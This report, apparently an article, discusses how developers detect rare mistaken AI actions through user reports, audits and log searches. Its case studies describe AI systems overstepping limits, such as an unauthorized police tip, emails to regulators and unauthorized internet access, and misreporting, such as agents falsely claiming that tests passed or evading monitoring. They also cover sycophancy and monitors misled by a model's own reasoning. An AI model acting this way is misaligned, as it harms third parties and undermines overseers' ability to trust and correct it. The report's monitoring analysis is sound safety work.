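# Using User Reports to Detect Rare Mistaken Actions by AI Models

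## What is a mistaken model action, and what are user reports for?

AI models can take actions that nobody asked for. A chatbot can close a conversation, and an AI agent with access to an email account could write to the police. Some of these actions are mistakes, and the person affected is often the first to know. A user report is a message in which a person affected by a system says it did something wrong. Developers collect these reports partly because they hope to learn about mistakes too rare to have appeared in their own tests.

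Ending a chat is a good example because the rules for it are public. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. It presented the feature mainly as exploratory work on AI welfare, which concerns whether models may have interests that people ought to weigh. In tests before release, Opus 4 had tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when given the option.

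Claude may end a chat only when the user explicitly asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. The company expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, even when discussing highly controversial issues.

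When Claude ends a chat, the user sees the notice "Claude has ended this chat" and can't send any more messages in it. The rest of the account is unaffected. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, so a long conversation is not lost. A "Give feedback" button appears next to the button for starting a new chat. Anthropic calls the chat-ending feature an ongoing experiment and asks users who encounter a "surprising use" of it to press the feedback button or rate Claude's message using the thumbs buttons.

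The feature has since gained a second purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" since November 12, 2026, and ending the chat is the main way of enforcing this rule, as Sood (2026) noted in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. A mistaken ending is therefore more than a nuisance, because it now also suggests that the user broke a rule.

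It is less clear which models and products have the feature today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* says it operates on Claude.ai, the chat product, and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude Code seems to be a recent addition. *Section 5*, an online summary of the assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists the lack of such a tool in Claude Code among the consistent concerns that model voiced in welfare interviews. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write only that "some Claude models" have the ability, and EconoTimes names just the original two models.

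### Firings and misfires

A model-initiated action is a consequential step that an AI system takes without the user having asked for it, such as Claude closing a chat on its own judgment. Each occurrence is a firing, whether right or wrong. A misfire is a firing that the developer's rules were not meant to allow. Chats that Claude closes at the user's request are not firings, but they end with the same notice, so a developer that counted notices would overcount firings.

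Claude could wrongly close a chat in several ways. It might close one that contains no abuse, or close an abusive one at the first insult, before trying to redirect the conversation. It might also close a chat with someone in danger, which its instructions rule out however badly that person has behaved. That last mistake is probably the worst, and a reviewer who read only the insults could think Claude was right to close the chat.

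Two ratios describe how common misfires are. Suppose that in one month Claude has 100 million conversations and ends 10,000 of them, and that 200 of those endings are misfires. The misfire share is the fraction of firings that are misfires, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The misfire rate is the number of misfires divided by the number of all conversations (or tasks, for an agent), here 2 per million. The share helps show how far to trust the model when it acts, and the rate shows how likely an ordinary conversation is to go wrong in this way. One can change without the other. If a new version of the model ended twice as many conversations with the same accuracy, the misfire rate would double and the misfire share would stay at 2%.

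Outsiders can work out neither for the conversations Claude has actually ended. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic published no figures on how often Claude uses the tool, either in 2025 or with the new policy, so outsiders can't check the company's statement about the "vast majority" of users. The phrase is also loose, because it would hold even if 100,000 out of 100 million users (0.1%) had encountered the feature.

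### Who or what acted

A user whose chat stops may not know why. The model may have ended the chat itself by calling a tool, which is a function it can use. If so, the decision came from how the model interpreted the conversation.

A classifier, rather than the model, may have acted. A classifier is a separate program that checks text for certain kinds of content and triggers a fixed response when it finds them. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's outputs, and for work on building frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over when the cybersecurity classifier triggers, so Fable 5 does not make that decision. Under Anthropic's policy, a real-time block does not by itself mean that the user violated anything.

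The remaining possibility is that people at the company acted after something flagged the account. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, a little over one appeal in ten. Staff can hardly have read every case at about 63,000 bans a day, so much of this enforcement is presumably automatic too, with people writing the rules and hearing the appeals.

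Chat endings by the model and switches by a classifier are both model-initiated actions, because the "AI system" in the definition includes the classifiers built around a model. A ban that staff decide on is the company's action, even if software flagged the case. Reports to the authorities under Anthropic's child-safety rules are also the company's actions. Anthropic sent 15,079 of them to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images, and Claude did not decide to send them.

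The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. A model that closes chats too readily needs different training or instructions, while an oversensitive classifier may only need a higher threshold. A wrongful ban calls for a better review process. A message such as "Claude shut me out" could describe any of these, so whoever receives it must first look up which one happened.

### Misfire or unpopular rule?

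Many firings annoy users but are what the developer intended. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" gets the user moved down to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to trigger on biology in general, then it is working as intended when it triggers on a student's harmless homework question about viruses, and the student's complaint is about the rule. If the same classifier triggered on a question about tax law, that would be a misfire, because nobody meant the rule to cover it.

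A weakness of this definition is that the developer writes the rules that decide what counts as its own mistake. A company could reduce its count of mistakes to almost zero by widening the rules to allow whatever the system did. But counting every unwelcome action as a mistake seems worse, because the total would then depend mostly on how easily users take offence. A better answer is to publish the rules and record complaints about them separately, so that the complaints can inform the next revision.

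Some cases stay unclear even with published rules. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which guards torture a prisoner, and Claude closes the chat. Anthropic's announcement of the cruelty rule, as Goa quotes it, exempts "dark creative themes", along with ordinary frustration, pushback and testing. If Claude closed the chat at the first request, this is a misfire on any reading, because Claude hadn't tried to redirect the conversation first. But suppose Claude had offered a less explicit version, and the novelist had asked for more gore six times, with mounting insults. The exemption for dark fiction still applies to the cruelty rule, but the same Anthropic policy separately prohibits content that glorifies graphic violence, and the insults no longer look like part of the book. Two careful reviewers with the full transcript could disagree about whether closing this second chat was a mistake.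 The novelist's complaint might be identical in both cases.

Counting such cases separately is more honest than forcing them into one category or the other. If the invented month had 100 borderline endings in addition to its 200 clear misfires, the misfire share would be between 2% and 3%.

Failing to act when action was due is a different error from a misfire, where the model acts by mistake. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a journalist describes trying to provoke Claude into ending the conversation, but the model kept chatting. Perhaps it should have stopped, but one person's provocations may well fall short of a "last resort", so the episode is weak evidence of a fault. No notice appears on screen when a model fails to act, and a user who wanted the conversation to continue has little reason to complain.

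### Why tests miss rare mistakes

Before release, a developer might test a model in thousands or hundreds of thousands of conversations. A mistake that occurs once in several million conversations probably won't appear in any of them. Once the model handles millions of conversations a day, the same mistake may happen daily.

Longer test runs would help with that, but they would do less about the choice of test cases. Tests can only reveal failures in situations that somebody thought of or built a simulator to produce. Users bring situations that no tester thought of, such as two siblings insulting each other through a shared account, or a nurse asking about overdoses in her third language. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights as Fable 5, and the model did not always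 mention it in its written reasoning. It is hard to know how much this affects rare actions such as ending a chat, but it is a reason not to treat a clean test record as proof of good behavior in use.

### Waiting for reports and searching the records

So the search for mistakes has to continue after release. It can take two forms, named after practices in drug and vaccine monitoring. Passive surveillance relies on people to report harm, such as through the feedback button under an ended chat. Active surveillance involves searching records for harm whether or not anyone has reported it. One simple version is the random audit, in which experts review a random sample of firings or conversations.

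A developer that can audit its firings still needs user reports, partly because a small sample can miss a small cluster of mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 misfires in the invented month hit people writing fiction in Portuguese. An audit of 500 of the 10,000 firings would find, on average, one of those 20, too few to reveal a pattern. Users also know things that the transcript leaves out, such as whether the threat in a message was a line from a play. An audit can only cover actions that the developer records and thinks to check, but affected people can report any action.

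Users report only some misfires, and some of their reports are wrong. The reporting rate is the probability that a misfire leads to a report. If 20 of the month's 200 misfires are reported, the rate is 10%. Suppose the developer also receives 30 false reports, which describe a misfire where none occurred. A false report need not be made in bad faith. For example, a novelist might sincerely mistake a correctly applied rule for a malfunction. The precision of reports is the fraction that describe real misfires, which here is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The developer sees only the 50 reports. It can estimate their precision by investigating them, but it cannot work out the total number of misfires from them alone, because they contain no information about the 180 that nobody reported.

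The reports can still show where to look. If eight of the 50 messages describe chats that closed in the middle of a Portuguese short story, all in the week after an update, the developer may have a signal, meaning a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation but doesn't prove a cause. Engineers can then pull every Portuguese chat that closed that week, including those whose users never wrote in.

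## Which mistaken actions can a user see?

Users can complain only about mistakes that somebody notices, and many mistaken actions happen where no user can see them. A user can see a chat close, but an email that an agent sends to a stranger may be visible only to the stranger, who may not know that an AI wrote it.

### How misfires get lost

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to a public database of AI incidents as a funnel. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognize it as an AI failure. A record of it must exist, survive and reach someone who reports it. Finally, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident.

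With small changes, the same funnel describes how a misfire reaches the developer. Someone must notice it, recognize it as an AI system's mistake, have a record such as a transcript or a message, and send a report. The developer must then capture the report by filing it where the right people will read it. A complaint may never get that far if it is posted on social media or if a support agent files it as a billing question.

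The losses from each stage multiply. The table below uses invented numbers to follow 1,000 wrongly ended chats and 1,000 mistaken emails from AI agents to outsiders. Each percentage is the share of the remaining mistakes that pass that stage.

| Stage | Ended chats | Left of 1,000 | Emails to outsiders | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 100% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Recognized as an AI system's mistake | 50% | 500 | 25% | 50 |
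| Recorded | 100% | 500 | 80% | 40 |
| Reported | 20% | 100 | 25% | 10 |
| Captured by the developer | 80% | 80 | 40% | 4 |

The reporting rate is 10% for the chats and 1% for the emails. A developer that compared the 80 captured reports about chats with the 4 about emails would conclude that wrongly ended chats were 20 times as common, even though the two mistakes happened equally often. Moderate losses at each stage build up quickly. Five stages that each let half the cases through would leave only 3% of them.

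The final count is proportional to the share of cases that gets through each stage, so tripling any one share triples the count. Suppose every email from an agent included a line saying that an AI wrote it and where to complain. If that raised recognition from 25% to 75%, the developer would capture 12 reports instead of 4. Ended chats offer less room for improvement because everyone already notices them.

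Differences between groups of people also compound across the stages, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. If speakers of one language are 80% as likely as others to get through each of the five stages, the developer hears about mistaken actions affecting them about a third as often. The public databases therefore tend to contain sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking consumers and miss harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people.

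A case study in the same paper gives some idea of how much an incident database can miss. The researchers estimated that in 2025 US users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For that year they found only six cases of individual people in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news articles. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. It also includes failures to act, which are not misfires, and most single conversations would never make the news. Still, the estimate would have to be several hundred thousand times too high for the database to be close to complete.

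### Ended chats and police referrals

A wrongly ended chat is the mistaken action most likely to be reported, because the user sees the notice and the feedback button at once. The user may still not know that it was a mistake. Someone whose chat was closed after they swore at Claude once might wrongly assume that the rules allow Claude to end a chat for that.

A referral to the police is much harder for the user to see. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and do. Trained staff then review each flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall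 risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Staff decide whether to make such a referral, so it is the company's action and not the model's. But the process starts with an automated flag, and if a model contacted the police directly, a wrongly reported user would have just as much trouble finding out.

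A banned user soon finds out about the ban and can appeal it. OpenAI describes no notice to users it refers to the police, and no way to appeal the referral. Some users might guess from the ban that they had been referred. Others would find out when officers came to the door, or never find out if the police investigated quietly and dropped the case. Winning an appeal against the ban would not undo the referral, because the police would already have the information.

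Telling the user about a referral right away could lead someone who really is planning an attack to bring it forward or destroy evidence. This is a much weaker reason to withhold notice once the police have closed the case. A notice sent then would let people report wrongful referrals, though some investigations would probably need a longer delay.

Without such notices, a lack of complaints is almost no evidence that the referrals are accurate. The police can spot these mistakes more easily than the user, because they often find out whether there was a threat. OpenAI could ask them what came of each referral. The answers would be especially useful because OpenAI's criteria are flexible, which probably leads it to refer more real threats but also more fiction and bad jokes. The company keeps the criteria flexible because, in its view, people planning violence may leave out the target, the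 method or the time.

Alerts to parents are easier to check. When OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations, the company may send an email, text message or push notification to a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. A parent who receives a false alarm will probably ask the teenager about it soon, and the family will then know about the mistake. OpenAI learns of it only if one of them reports it.

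### When a model contacts the authorities itself

An AI agent with email access could write to the authorities without human review. Claude Opus 4 did this in tests that Anthropic described when it released the model in May 2025. The testers gave the model access to tools, told it to take initiative, and showed it serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for. In one invented scenario, Claude emailed the US Food and Drug Administration about fabricated data in a drug trial. In others, it locked users out of computer systems. Anthropic warned that such actions could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

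These tests show that a model can contact an outside body on its own judgment, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, because they involved unusual instructions and unusually broad access. If an accountant tested a fraud detector on made-up invoices, an agent that saw only the invoices might mistake the accountant for a criminal.

Anthropic has since changed the rules. Claude's constitution, by Askell and Carlsmith, asks the model to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option", at least for now. The stated reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers. In 2025, reviewers could have disagreed about whether a particular email to a regulator was a mistake. Under the current rule, such an email is a mistake if nobody authorized it, even if the accusation is true.

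The new rule makes such misfires easier to classify, but it doesn't make them easier for users to see. The accountant might find the email in the "sent" folder if the agent used the accountant's account. Otherwise, the regulator might be the only one who knows. A complaint from the accused would also need careful checking, because a guilty user has as much reason as an innocent one to say that the model got the facts wrong.

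### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and neither the police nor Anthropic noticed for more than two months. The model was in an automated Anthropic test, with no user involved, in which it had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. Anthropic acknowledged that they did not rule out submitting forms, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

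One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude filled in the form for a real killing. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of the perpetrator. Claude also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

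The tip went to spam and, according to the police statement in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets tips. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the submission, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on October 8, according to Anthropic's own account. The police say in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that they found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

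Anthropic made the case public on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report sorts the unintended actions into four categories, one of which is a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". Besides the tip, Fortune mentions a case in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic thinks that in the Philadelphia case Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company stopped the testing process and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

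Sending the tip was a mistaken action, because Anthropic says Claude should not have submitted the form. A reviewer with only the written instructions might have accepted it, since the instructions didn't cover forms and a short message to the police doesn't look "destructive" in the way deleting a file does.

The police probably would not have caught the mistake even if the tip had not gone to spam. A detective would have read a vague, anonymous message with no sign that an AI had written it. The detective might have spent a day asking questions on that street, found nothing, and concluded that the tip came from a confused or dishonest member of the public. Two records survived, one with the police and one with Anthropic, and only Anthropic's showed who had written the message. Anthropic says that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That is probably true of this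 tip, but largely because it went to spam.

### False calls from Apple's Crash Detection

Recipients sometimes notice mistakes, as with Apple's Crash Detection, which was introduced in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and new Apple Watches. When a device senses what seems to be a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm, then calls the emergency services unless the owner cancels in time. Roller coasters and falls on ski slopes also set it off. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that the emergency center in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 such calls between January 13 and January 22.

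Many skiers could not have reported the mistaken calls, because they missed the alarm under their winter clothing and did not know that their phone had called anyone. The dispatchers noticed because they had to deal with every call, and they often learned that the supposed victim was fine and still skiing. Apple had released software updates late in 2022 meant to reduce false calls.

The Philadelphia police had none of the dispatchers' advantages. Dispatchers have to answer an emergency call, while a web form can go unread. They hear in the automated call that it comes from a device, and they usually have a number to call back. Dispatchers also received many false calls from the same few ski areas, so the pattern was obvious within days, whereas the police had only a single anonymous tip.

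Developers could give recipients some of these advantages. An agent's messages could state that an AI wrote them and include a reply address that reaches a person. Developers could also ask organizations that receive many of these messages, such as police forces and regulators, to send back any that look wrong. Labels would not have kept the Philadelphia tip out of the spam folder, however. An agent that misbehaves might also leave the label out, so it would be safer for the email or browsing tool to add it automatically.

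### Searching the logs

If neither users nor recipients notice a mistake, the developer can still search its own records for it. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in the summer of 2026, after finding that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a setup error left the connection open.

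Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

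Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed them all. The search found the same four incidents again and no others at least as severe. The four incidents consisted of seven test runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts searched.

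Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take people about 770,000 hours, or more than 380 working years. An AI reviewer is far cheaper, but if it wrongly raised the alarm on only one harmless transcript in a thousand, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms alongside the seven real cases, and people would have to sort them out. Anthropic has not published the cost of the search or its number of false alarms.

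Even a search this large can miss things, and it can find only the kind of problem it is designed to find. Claude had already sent the Philadelphia tip when Anthropic published the results of the large scan on September 9, but the company didn't discover the tip until almost three weeks later. The test may not have been among the 481 million transcripts, or the reviewer may have overlooked it or judged it less severe than the break-ins, as Anthropic now does. In any of these cases, "no other case as severe" is a much weaker finding than "no other mistakes".

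The model's own words can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most worrying incident. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. People can make the same error as the first type of monitor. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what Claude had written.

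A developer also can't search records it doesn't hold. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute found the problem because it had run the test itself. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers can also keep their logs private. Searching ordinary customer conversations raises a further problem, because a program, and sometimes a person, has to read private messages.

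Even so, log searches can find mistakes that users have almost no chance of seeing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then told the user, with a green check mark, that the tests had been converted. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission. A user who trusted the agent's summary would have had nothing to report. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Even a modest search finds plenty of cases at a rate of 2%, but the break-ins at Anthropic were millions of times rarer.

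Outsiders can do little to check what a company finds in its own logs. In a September 2 letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs the congressman had asked for. The company had also not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, so at least one outside group can look for incidents the company missed.

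## What have user reports found so far?

User reports have helped expose faults that affected a large share of a product's users and have revealed striking single incidents. No public case clearly shows user reports exposing a rare misfire, such as a model closing a few harmless chats in every million. Many of the faults below are not misfires, because the system gave bad answers but took no action of its own. They still show what users notice and how quickly companies respond.

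### Faults that affected many people at once

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how users posted examples online in which the model endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

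OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday they were sure that the model was misbehaving, so detection took about three days. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the fault could appear in almost any conversation. OpenAI did not publish the number of complaints or the share of answers affected.

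Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

User feedback may have helped cause the sycophancy. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a rise in thumbs-down ratings would have been an unreliable way to detect the problem. Posts that showed what the model had written were more useful. It is unclear how much they sped up the reversal, since OpenAI lists user feedback as only one of the signals it was watching.

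Anthropic took much longer to find three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that handles much longer texts. It started on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third interfered with how the model chose its next word.

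Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing fault on September 4, according to the status notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*. That was 30 days after the fault began.

The reports were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. Together they looked random and pointed to no single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error.

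Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers had trouble examining the failures they needed to reproduce. They could read conversations submitted through the feedback button, but complaints on social media often gave them only a description.

The early weeks of the routing fault are a discouraging precedent for finding rare misfires through user reports. The fault affected 0.8% of requests, or 8,000 per million, yet for more than three weeks complaints were not enough to reveal it. The invented misfire rate used earlier, 2 per million conversations, is 4,000 times lower. But the comparison is a little unfair, because users notice a closed chat much more easily than a slightly worse answer.

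### Cars that braked for no reason

Tesla owners reported phantom braking, which fits the definition of a misfire much better. Their cars sometimes braked hard on the highway with nothing in the way, which a driver notices at once.

In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners said their cars braked without warning while they were using driver-assistance features, often repeatedly in a single drive. The regulator knew of no crashes or injuries when it opened the case. By May it had 758 complaints, although news coverage had probably encouraged more owners to write in. The investigation had not led to a recall by late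 2025.

There was initially fewer than one complaint for every thousand cars. This was still enough to start an investigation, partly because the complaints all reached one public body that knew the make and model year of each car. That body could also require Tesla to hand over its records. The complaints could not show how often the cars braked by mistake, since one owner might report a dozen episodes in one message and another might report none.

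### Striking single incidents

Some mistakes are so odd that people post about them online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such posts on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They were interested in scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that its developer or user did not intend, and in related behavior such as ignoring direct instructions.

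The search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with a word for misbehavior or a reaction such as shock. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted to see the conversation itself. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

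Most of the evidence was moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. A score of 5 allows for partial evidence or minor misbehavior. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the two experts agreed with each other. This suggests that Claude can read a post much as an expert would, but neither Claude nor the experts could be sure that a screenshot was genuine.

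Many of the incidents were model-initiated actions. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop. Claude removed adult content from a user's configuration file without mentioning it. The incident that scored 8 began when Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used software library matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh was not the agent's user, but unlike the police in Philadelphia, he could easily tell what had happened, and he wrote about it himself.

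The number of incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject is unlikely to explain all of the rise. But agents were also becoming more capable and more widely used. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no count of all the interactions in which an incident could have happened, so they can't say whether an agent was more likely to misbehave in March than in October.

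Later counts are just as hard to interpret. The researchers' monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year up to that point. But the July figure is close to the 319 incidents from the month ending in mid-March. If the project was still counting in the same way, recorded incidents fell by about half between mid-March and June, even though people were probably using agents more.

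A program could find a new post on X within minutes, while databases based on news stories can take months to add an incident. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers found on X.

### Incidents that developers and testers found

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, shows that much of the public record comes from sources other than user reports. In June 2026, it listed 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published system cards, which describe new models and how they behaved in testing and early use, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

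METR's catalogue doesn't list user reports among its sources, although users may have been the first to notice some of the incidents that companies later described. METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened in real use, but it doesn't say who noticed them or how long that took. The catalogue also can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and included public cases only if they were described in enough detail, which a user's screenshot often wouldn't provide.

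METR says routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, because no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Logs are therefore probably a better source than user complaints for detecting deceptive agents. METR also says companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

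### Doctors' comments on AI scribes

AI scribes listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. The doctor was in the room and is supposed to check each note before signing it, so one might expect doctors to report mistakes in the notes well. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors at a large US hospital system sent through one scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025.

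Doctors wrote comments on only 467 of 50,123 appointments (0.93%). Just 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any, and one doctor wrote 151, nearly a third of the total. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the rest by topic. The most common topic was medication errors, such as wrong names or doses, with 72 comments. Sleep medicine was next with 67, which seem to have come mainly from a single sleep specialist. A hospital that ranked its problems by number of comments might have concluded that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

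The comments revealed risks, including invented diagnoses and missing details about surgery. The researchers treat the comments as signs that problems exist, not as a measure of how common those problems are. Doctors may correct a mistake in the note without telling anyone. They could comment on each appointment in the app, but the researchers studied the comments in bulk afterwards, so the study doesn't show how quickly the hospital could have spotted a particular fault.

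An audit of other scribes suggests that the comments may miss many errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products had written from the same 142 consultations, some of which were invented for testing. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and two other models then tried to refute the important ones. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was.

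Even if only the lowest of these figures applied to the US hospital system, about 14,000 of its 50,123 notes would have contained a failure, and the 467 comments would have covered at most about 3% of them. The comparison is rough because the products and patients differed and AI models made the judgments in the audit. But the failure rate would have to be about 30 times lower for the comments to be able to cover every faulty note.

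*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments that a smaller company collected on a scribe called Hyperscribe over about three months in late 2025. The team linked each one to an investigation. Some led to a fix, such as new instructions that helped the scribe tell past medication orders from current ones. Others were misunderstandings, as when a doctor expected the scribe to fill in a field that had to be triggered by hand. One concerned "cross-patient data contamination", presumably meaning that one patient's information ended up in another's record. The team could not immediately find the cause.

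### A slow change on Reddit

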